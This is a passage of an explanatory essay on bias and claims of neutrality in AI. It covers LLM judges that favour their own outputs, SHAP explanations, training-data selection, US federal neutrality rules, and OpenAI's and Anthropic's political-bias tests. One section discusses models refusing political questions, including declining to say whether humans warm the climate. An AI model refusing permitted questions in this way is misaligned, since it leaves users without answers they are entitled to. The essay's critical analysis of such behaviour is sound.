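When a model judges its own work, it is even harder to tell whether its preference is deserved or biased. In 2025 Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues separated the two by using tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were right. But when a strong model was wrong, it still tended to prefer its own answer to a correct one. Researchers can't separate the two explanations as clearly when a model prefers the advice it gave a grieving user, because there is no right answer to check that advice against.

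The bias can extend to related models. Dawei Li and colleagues, also in 2025, found that judges favoured models trained on the judge's own outputs or on those of a closely related model. They called this "preference leakage". If a company used one large model both to write training examples for a small model and to grade it, the small model's score would partly measure its resemblance to the large one.

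A language model used as a judge still brings annotators' positions into the test, because developers trained it on text and ratings that people produced. Using a model mostly makes those positions harder to trace. It can also make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. If ten runs of one model all call a remark insulting, they may be repeating a single error, so their agreement is weaker evidence of how people will take the remark than the same judgment by ten annotators from different countries.

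A judge that applies the rules well may still miss what has gone wrong. In the experiment on AI agents with assigned beliefs, the AI reviewer and the human experts both accepted most of the reports they read, so the problem may be judging one finished report at a time.

### Explanations and their hidden choices

"Feature importance" methods are used to explain a program's particular output by giving each piece of input a number that represents its influence. A bank might learn that an applicant's income added 0.3 to her score and her debts subtracted 0.2. Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021), in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, argue that such methods contain choices that suit some purposes and people better than others, although their inventors tend to present them as desirable for everyone.

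Many inventors start from axioms, rules that they think any good explanation should obey. One common axiom requires the influences to add up:

output = baseline output + influence of feature 1 + influence of feature 2 + …

The baseline is the output for some standard case, such as an average applicant. This works well for a program that adds points for each feature. But suppose a bank's program gives a 1 (approve) only to people with both a high income and large savings, and a 0 to everyone else, and the baseline case is a person with neither. SHAP, a popular method that uses a game theory formula for dividing a team's winnings, would explain an approval by giving income and savings 0.5 each. The numbers add up to 1, as the axiom requires. But an applicant with neither could wrongly conclude that a higher income would get her halfway to a loan, when a higher income alone would not change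 the program's output.

Another choice is how to treat correlated features. Suppose a program never receives an applicant's race but uses her postcode, and people of different races mostly live in different areas. A method that changes one input at a time will attribute no influence to race, while a method that accounts for the link between race and postcode may attribute a good deal. The first method describes what the program computes, which may be what a programmer looking for a bug wants. A regulator investigating discrimination needs something like the second, which comes closer to describing what happens to applicants.

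Hancox-Li and Kumar also cite a study in which data scientists trusted charts made with SHAP although many could not describe what the charts showed. They recommend that developers test explanations on people who have a real problem to solve, and involve the people affected by the decisions. They would also design charts to discourage overconfidence, for example by showing more uncertainty for closely connected features. Some of their suggestions go further and favour displays that deliberately allow several readings. Such displays might make an overconfident data scientist more careful, but someone who has just been refused a loan needs a clear explanation of what to change.

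They are right that a proof does not settle which axioms to choose. The proof that only one formula satisfies a set of axioms holds for everyone, but a person who needs a different kind of explanation can reject the axioms. Their advice to use benchmarks with extreme caution, or avoid them, is less convincing. *Gender Shades* was itself a benchmark, and without a common test it could not have shown that three companies' products failed the same group of people.

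### Numbers as a source of authority

*Gender Shades* is probably one of the best-known works in AI ethics, and its success raises the question of what happens to complaints made without numbers. For *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, David Widder interviewed 75 people between 2021 and 2023. Most worked in technology companies, and 57 were men. Many regarded ethics as a chore that kept them from their real work. One machine learning engineer, the only woman on her team, worked out how to complete the forms for releasing a product, and her colleagues left the job to her from then on.

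Some tried to raise the status of ethics by making it look more like engineering. Companies often ask developers to fill in a "model card", a short document describing what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. One engineer complained that his answers were "subjective", because a colleague might have answered differently. His team was building software to calculate as much of the card as possible. This would help with an error rate, which should not depend on who fills in the card, but not with a question such as whether anyone should use the model to screen job applicants. On that kind of question, a colleague's different answer might be the most useful information on the card.

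A woman who worked on virtual reality had less success. Her team's software showed users a pair of white hands, and she asked for other skin colours and a version for people with one hand. She first cited research on how diversity attracts customers, then said she had found it strange to see white hands in place of her own. She worried her colleagues would treat this as a personal quirk. They told her nobody had asked for the feature, and eventually made the hands grey.

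Widder argues that when ethics gains its authority from numbers, complaints based on experience lose theirs to the same extent. His interviews show that people do dismiss such complaints, but they can't establish an exact trade-off, because he did not choose participants to represent the industry and cannot know how the woman's colleagues would have treated a survey. Porter's history suggests another reading, that people use numbers because others already distrust their judgement. On that account, her colleagues would have discounted her experience even if model cards had never existed.

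One person's report is enough to establish that white hands can bother a user, and the team could have confirmed this by asking a few more people. Finding out how many users feel the same way requires a count, which a company may reasonably want before it spends money. But companies tend to count what they already record, and the records of users who stay contain little evidence of a problem that drives others away.

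Widder would keep measurement, but he proposes "humble technical practices", in which people who produce a number also explain what it cannot show, so that other kinds of knowledge are considered too. For example, a count of requests from paying customers might have supported the team's claim that nobody wanted other skin colours. Under a humble practice, the team would have added that the count left out people who had tried the headset, seen someone else's hands, and decided not to buy it.

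## Claims that language models can be neutral

The text used to train a language model can leave people out, but this is easy to miss. The model has learned from the writing of millions of people, so its answers don't seem to reflect any one person's point of view. It writes in the same even tone for everyone, has no career or political party that could make a reader suspect bias, and can argue either side of most questions.

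*From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) describes two ideas of where a language model's answers come from. Companies tend to present their models as impartial instruments that speak from nowhere. Neuman thinks a model might speak from everywhere, because it contains many social identities without living as any of them. Haraway treated both claims as versions of the god trick when people made them about themselves. Looking at how developers make a language model helps show whether either claim fits one.

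### Where selection enters

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. They can gather only what people have published, and they filter out pages they consider useless or offensive. Murray-Rust and colleagues mention C4, a collection whose makers tried to remove harmful material but also removed African American English and text about LGBTQ people. Other developers choose a viewpoint on purpose, as Te Hiku Media does by training Māori language models on material that the community controls.

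Prediction can narrow the range of views further. Suppose 60% of the texts on some question favour one answer and 40% favour another. A model that always gives the most likely answer will never give the second. Developers can make the model vary its answers, but each user still sees only one.

In the next stage, people compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model towards the answers these raters prefer. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes a 2023 study in which Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with American opinion polls. Models trained only on internet text came closer to the views of people with lower incomes and less education, while those also trained on human feedback came closer to the views of liberal, richer and better-educated people. Companies have since replaced all these models, but the study suggests that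 feedback can move a model from one group's opinions to another's without making it neutral.

Developers also write rules for how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, and train the model to follow them. Finally, whoever builds a product adds a system prompt, which contains instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that users usually cannot see. Such context can greatly affect a model's answers. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite an audit in which framing explained about 90% of the variance in models' answers to a political quiz.

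Cyc's engineers decided what everybody knows and typed it in one statement at a time. The makers of a language model decide much less by hand, but each decision affects millions of answers, and it is harder to trace an answer to the decision that produced it.

### Why more text does not guarantee more viewpoints

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that a large collection of training text is not necessarily diverse. The developers of GPT-2, an early language model, trained it on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that at most 15% were women or girls. Harassment also drives some people off large websites, and the smaller sites they move to are less likely to be included in the training text.

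Collecting more text from the same places does not correct this. Suppose developers pick n pages at random from a site where men write 67% of the pages. Chance will move men's share of the sample up or down by about

√(0.67 × 0.33 / n)

The standard error of men's share is 1.5 percentage points for 1,000 pages and 0.05 points for a million. But men's share will stay about 17 points above half however many pages the developers collect. A larger sample describes the people who write on the site more precisely, but it adds no information about those who stay away.

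More text can still help a model learn rare views. If one page in 100,000 expresses some religious view, a million pages will contain about ten such pages, and a billion will contain about 10,000, which may be enough for a model to describe the view accurately. The argument from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* therefore applies better to the view a model gives by default than to the views it can explain when asked.

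### The illusion of objectivity

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett applied the feminist critique to scientists who use AI. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, they argued that an AI tool carries the standpoints of its developers and its training data. They described scientists' belief that a tool has no standpoint, or that it can represent every standpoint, as an "illusion of objectivity".

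Messeri and Crockett had in mind proposals to use AI in place of human participants in experiments, or to judge scientific papers more fairly than human reviewers. A psychologist who gives one model a questionnaire 1,000 times, for instance, may feel that she has surveyed a large and varied population. Messeri and Crockett worried that such illusions would lead scientists to stop looking for people whose views the AI doesn't represent, and so to ask a narrower range of questions.

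They warned that scientists might fall for the illusion, but did not measure how many do. The experiments on AI agents with assigned beliefs do show that such tools can favor one side. Scientists can guard against the illusion without giving up the tools. Once astronomers had measured how early some observers pressed the button, they kept using those observers. The psychologist could similarly compare the model's answers with those of real people, but only on questions that people have already answered.

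### The case for trying to be neutral

People can run an election fairly without a view from nowhere. A clerk who registers voters has political opinions, but her employer can require her to give every party's supporters the same forms and help, and can check whether she does. People who want neutral language models can ask for something similar, and they have a stronger reason to ask, since a single model answers far more people than any clerk.

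According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, its political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly see a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the instructions made many models give more neutral answers, which more users trusted. Trust is useful evidence, but people may also trust an answer because it flatters them.

CHAI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, from a research centre at Berkeley, proposes a measure that asks for less than agreement. Researchers would show an answer to people on each side of an issue and ask whether it represents their view fairly. They would then choose the answer with the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. Suppose they test three answers to a question about gun control:

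| Answer | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| B | 70% | 65% | 65% |
| C | 40% | 85% | 40% |

They should choose B, although each side prefers another answer. Nobody has to endorse B's conclusions, so an answer about vaccines could describe the objections fairly and still explain that the evidence is against them.

The method still requires somebody to decide who the sides are. A survey of Democrats and Republicans will not reveal that an answer misrepresents people who belong to neither party. People may also refuse to call an answer fair because it corrects a false belief they hold. CHAI accepts that the process will not always give an ideal result and offers the process as a default when nobody has more specific knowledge.

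### A neutrality rule for the US government

Neutrality is now a condition for selling language models to the US federal government. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), that allows agencies to buy only models whose developers follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it not to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

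The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, an example that would trouble almost anyone who cares about accuracy. But it also counts concepts such as systemic racism, unconscious bias and intersectionality as part of DEI, and Buolamwini and Gebru used intersectionality to find errors that anyone can check. A defender of the order can say that it restricts what developers build in and leaves users free to ask about anything. Still, its definition of neutrality is partisan, because the only dogma it names is one that its political opponents tend to support.

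The order also lets vendors meet part of the second principle by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results. This is closer to Haraway's advice than to a view from nowhere, because a company can make judgements as long as it discloses them.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) told agencies how to carry out the order. Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget, gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. They must ask vendors for at least a policy on acceptable use, a summary of how the model works, guides for users and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for system prompts, the results of political bias tests, and any changes the vendor made to satisfy a foreign government. The guidance sets no minimum score for models. It encourages but does not require agencies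 to apply it to national security systems. It expires after two years unless the office extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then drafted a contract clause. According to the law firm Venable (2026), the June 2026 draft barred contractors from intentionally embedding partisan judgements through their choice of training data, fine-tuning or system prompts. Developers must use these same methods to correct a model that leans one way. Read literally, the draft therefore put a developer who found and tried to correct a lean at more risk than one who never looked for it. A coalition that included the privacy group EPIC objected that the neutrality provision was technically infeasible, poorly defined and open to political misuse.

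GSA's final wording is milder. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA dropped the ban on embedding partisan judgements and now requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually. The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and for anything else it chooses, and may suspend its use at any time. This clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the next day a Pentagon official told purchasing staff that they must comply with the president's order and the December guidance, and gave them template contract language. The order therefore remains in force, but a company's duties depend partly on which agency is buying.

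### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested their models

Because the guidance contains no test of its own, companies' tests matter more. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) set out a method that uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, which the company took from American party platforms and cultural disputes. It wrote five questions on each topic, ranging from an angry liberal one to an angry conservative one. An answer counts as biased if it

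- dismisses the user's political view,
- amplifies that view,
- presents a political opinion as the model's own,
- covers one side where several legitimate views exist, or
- refuses to discuss politics without a valid reason.

OpenAI's own model, GPT-5 thinking, graded each answer for bias from 0 (least) to 1 (most). The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Angry questions produced more bias than calm ones, and angry liberal questions produced the most.

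OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in everyday use show signs of political bias. It attributes the low figure partly to the rarity of political questions. The rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in 1,000 concerned politics, to take a hypothetical figure, a rate of 0.01% of all answers could mean that 10% of the political ones were biased.

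Anthropic published a different test in November 2025. The test gave models pairs of opposite requests, such as to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens American healthcare and to argue that the Act weakens it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful and detailed. Across thousands of prompts, it rated Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed 97% of the time, Grok 4 96%, itself 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

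Anthropic checked the grading by having GPT-5 repeat it on 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user asked. The disagreement was therefore partly about what "even-handed" means. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic's admission that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

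Both companies judged themselves by standards they had set, and Anthropic judged its competitors by its own standard too. Both also had commercial reasons to do well. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Anthropic was advertising its neutrality while the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". But a self-interested test can still be good if others can repeat it, and Anthropic released its questions and method. OpenAI's scoring was also strict enough that even the answers it had written as examples of objectivity did not get a perfect score.

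Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. The company rewards even-handed answers during training and also asks for them in its system prompt. It has asked three outside organisations to review how its models handle political conversations and other questions of free expression. Scores this close to 100% no longer separate the better models very well, and the choice of questions matters more than another percentage point.

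### Refusing, balancing and treating like cases alike

In 2025 Jillian Fisher and colleagues argued that political neutrality in AI is impossible, because people make subjective choices at every stage of development, but that developers can approximate it. They took from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. Their suggestions ranged from refusing to answer to offering people a variety of models. Three approaches give quite different results when a user asks for the case for a higher minimum wage:

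| Approach | What the user gets | What somebody has to decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Nothing | Which subjects are too political |
| Balancing | The case for and the case against | Which views deserve a place |
| Treating like cases alike | The case for, as good as the case against that another user would get | Which requests are alike |

A model that declines to say whether humans are warming the climate treats a well-supported finding as a matter of opinion, even if refusing looks cautious. It also leaves the user's existing beliefs unchanged. A model that refused every political request would treat all sides equally, so both companies measure refusals as well as imbalance.

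Balancing opposing views is a mistake when it gives a discredited theory as much space as a sound one. The middle of the political spectrum is not neutral either. In *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, someone asks whether a model with a central score on a political quiz would be neutral or biased towards centrism. The same score could come from taking the centrist view of everything or from agreeing with the left on half the questions and the right on the other half. The middle also changes over time. In 1900, a model that followed the centre of opinion in most countries would have doubted that women should have the vote.

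Anthropic's test measures the third approach, and the results show how much that approach differs from balancing. According to eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed 94% of the time but acknowledged opposing views in only 28% of its answers. It mostly wrote the one-sided argument the user requested, whichever side that was. This suits a student preparing for a debate, but not a voter who thinks she is reading an impartial explanation.

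Treating like cases alike is the easiest of the three to check, because a tester can compare two answers without finding a neutral point between them. But the comparison is useful only if the two requests deserve equal treatment. A model should not defend the claim that smoking is harmless as helpfully as the claim that it causes cancer, at least when the user wants health advice. Whoever writes the pairs of requests has to leave such cases out or score them differently. That requires deciding which questions are settled, and people with different politics disagree about that too.

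### Describing a model's position

Murray-Rust and colleagues think "bias" is the wrong starting point for the search for neutrality, because calling something biased means that it departs from a standard. The law can supply that standard for a program that screens job applicants, but they argue that nothing supplies one for open conversation. They add that researchers seldom say what standard they are measuring against, citing a review in which 82% of 189 papers on bias in AI gave no working definition of the term.

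Murray-Rust and colleagues propose describing a model's "positionality" instead, meaning the place from which it in effect speaks. For each stage, from the training text to the conversation itself, they ask who did the work, what those people intended and what the system does. All three matter. For example, C4's makers intended to remove harmful pages, so a statement of their intentions would not have mentioned that the filter removed text in a dialect. Murray-Rust and colleagues find that statements about the people involved mostly concern annotators and users, who have little power, while companies describe themselves in terms of general virtues.

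Suppose a company wrote, "Most of our training text is in English, American contractors rated the answers, and our rules require both sides of the abortion debate." Critics could ask how the model handles questions from Kenya, or whether the abortion debate has only two sides. They would have far fewer specifics to question if the company said only that its model was neutral.

Anthropic's paired prompts supply a standard for one kind of unfairness, so the claim that conversation supplies no standard goes too far. Some faults also have nothing to do with position, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. If framing explains about 90% of the variance in a model's political answers, a short label such as "left-leaning" will often mislead. A useful description would have to include the questions and instructions that produced the lean.

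Murray-Rust and colleagues consider the objection that they have taken a concept made by and for marginalised people and applied it to corporate technology. They reply that standpoint theorists used the concept to explain why some people are believed less than they deserve, and that it can also explain why language models are believed more than they deserve. This use is reasonable, provided no company takes it as a reason to treat its model as one more voice that deserves to be heard.

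### Haraway's telescopes and today's cameras

Haraway wrote about instruments that produced pictures for people to interpret. Ye (2024) argues in *And Then the Hammer Broke* that Haraway's account no longer fits machine vision, because modern systems also interpret the pictures. An astronomer may receive a list of the objects in a patch of sky without looking at the picture. Ye writes that people used to play god with their instruments and are now more likely to treat the machine as the god.

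Ye thinks machines are bad at this role. Researchers once wrote rules by hand for recognising a house or a dog, and the rules failed because houses and dogs vary so much. They made progress by collecting large and varied sets of labelled pictures. They got closer to seeing everything by gathering many partial views, which resembles what Haraway recommended. Ye also argues that people who build a machine have to spell things out. A soldier may follow a vague and stirring idea of "the enemy", but an engineer who builds a weapon to find enemies has to collect pictures of them and label each one. When the machine fails, people notice the tool itself, as a carpenter notices a hammer when it breaks.

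Ye is right that the division of labour has changed, but the change can also make the god trick more persuasive. A detective who looks at a blurred photograph can see that it is blurred, but one who receives only a name and a match score may not think to ask about the picture. The false match that sent Christopher Gatlin to jail began with a poor picture. People who use such a system may never recognise its failures, even if its builders learn from them.

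Varied training data is not enough to make a view situated in Haraway's sense. She wanted people in different positions to be able to question each other, whereas training merges their contributions into one output. Two researchers had to build a test to find the faults in the commercial programs in *Gender Shades*. Ye claims only that building machine vision gives people occasions to reflect, which they may ignore, not that machine vision is morally good.

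### Who has the position, and who answers for it

In feminist philosophy, a position belongs to a person with a body, a history and something to lose. A language model may be trained on text about stairs, but it has never had to get past them in a wheelchair. It is even further from having achieved a standpoint. On this view, only the model's makers and users have positions, and the slant of its answers results from what they did.

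This keeps responsibility with people, but it may be hard to say which ones. Perhaps nobody at the company holds the opinion in the model's output or planned for it to appear there. That need not excuse the company, since manufacturers also answer for defects they did not intend. Suchman's located accountability suggests that those who chose the text, wrote the rules and built the product should each answer for their part.

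One can also say that a model has a position in a thinner sense, if its answers lean the same way across many prompts. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite research in which a model's own position persisted after users had asked it to play somebody else. Outsiders can measure such a leaning without knowing what anyone intended. However, a company might disown an opinion by attributing it to the model, which nobody can hold to account. Murray-Rust and colleagues try to avoid this problem by using "position" to describe how the model's words work in a conversation, without claiming that the model is a speaker.

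The thinner sense of neutrality can help people work out who is responsible for a one-sided answer. Suppose a school offers pupils a homework program built on a company's model, and a parent finds that it explains only the arguments for a local tax. If the model does this only with the school's system prompt, the school should be held responsible. If it favors the tax under any instructions, the company should be. If the pupil asked for a one-sided essay, perhaps nobody did anything wrong. The parent could tell these cases apart by running the same question with and without the school's instructions, but only if the school lets her see them.
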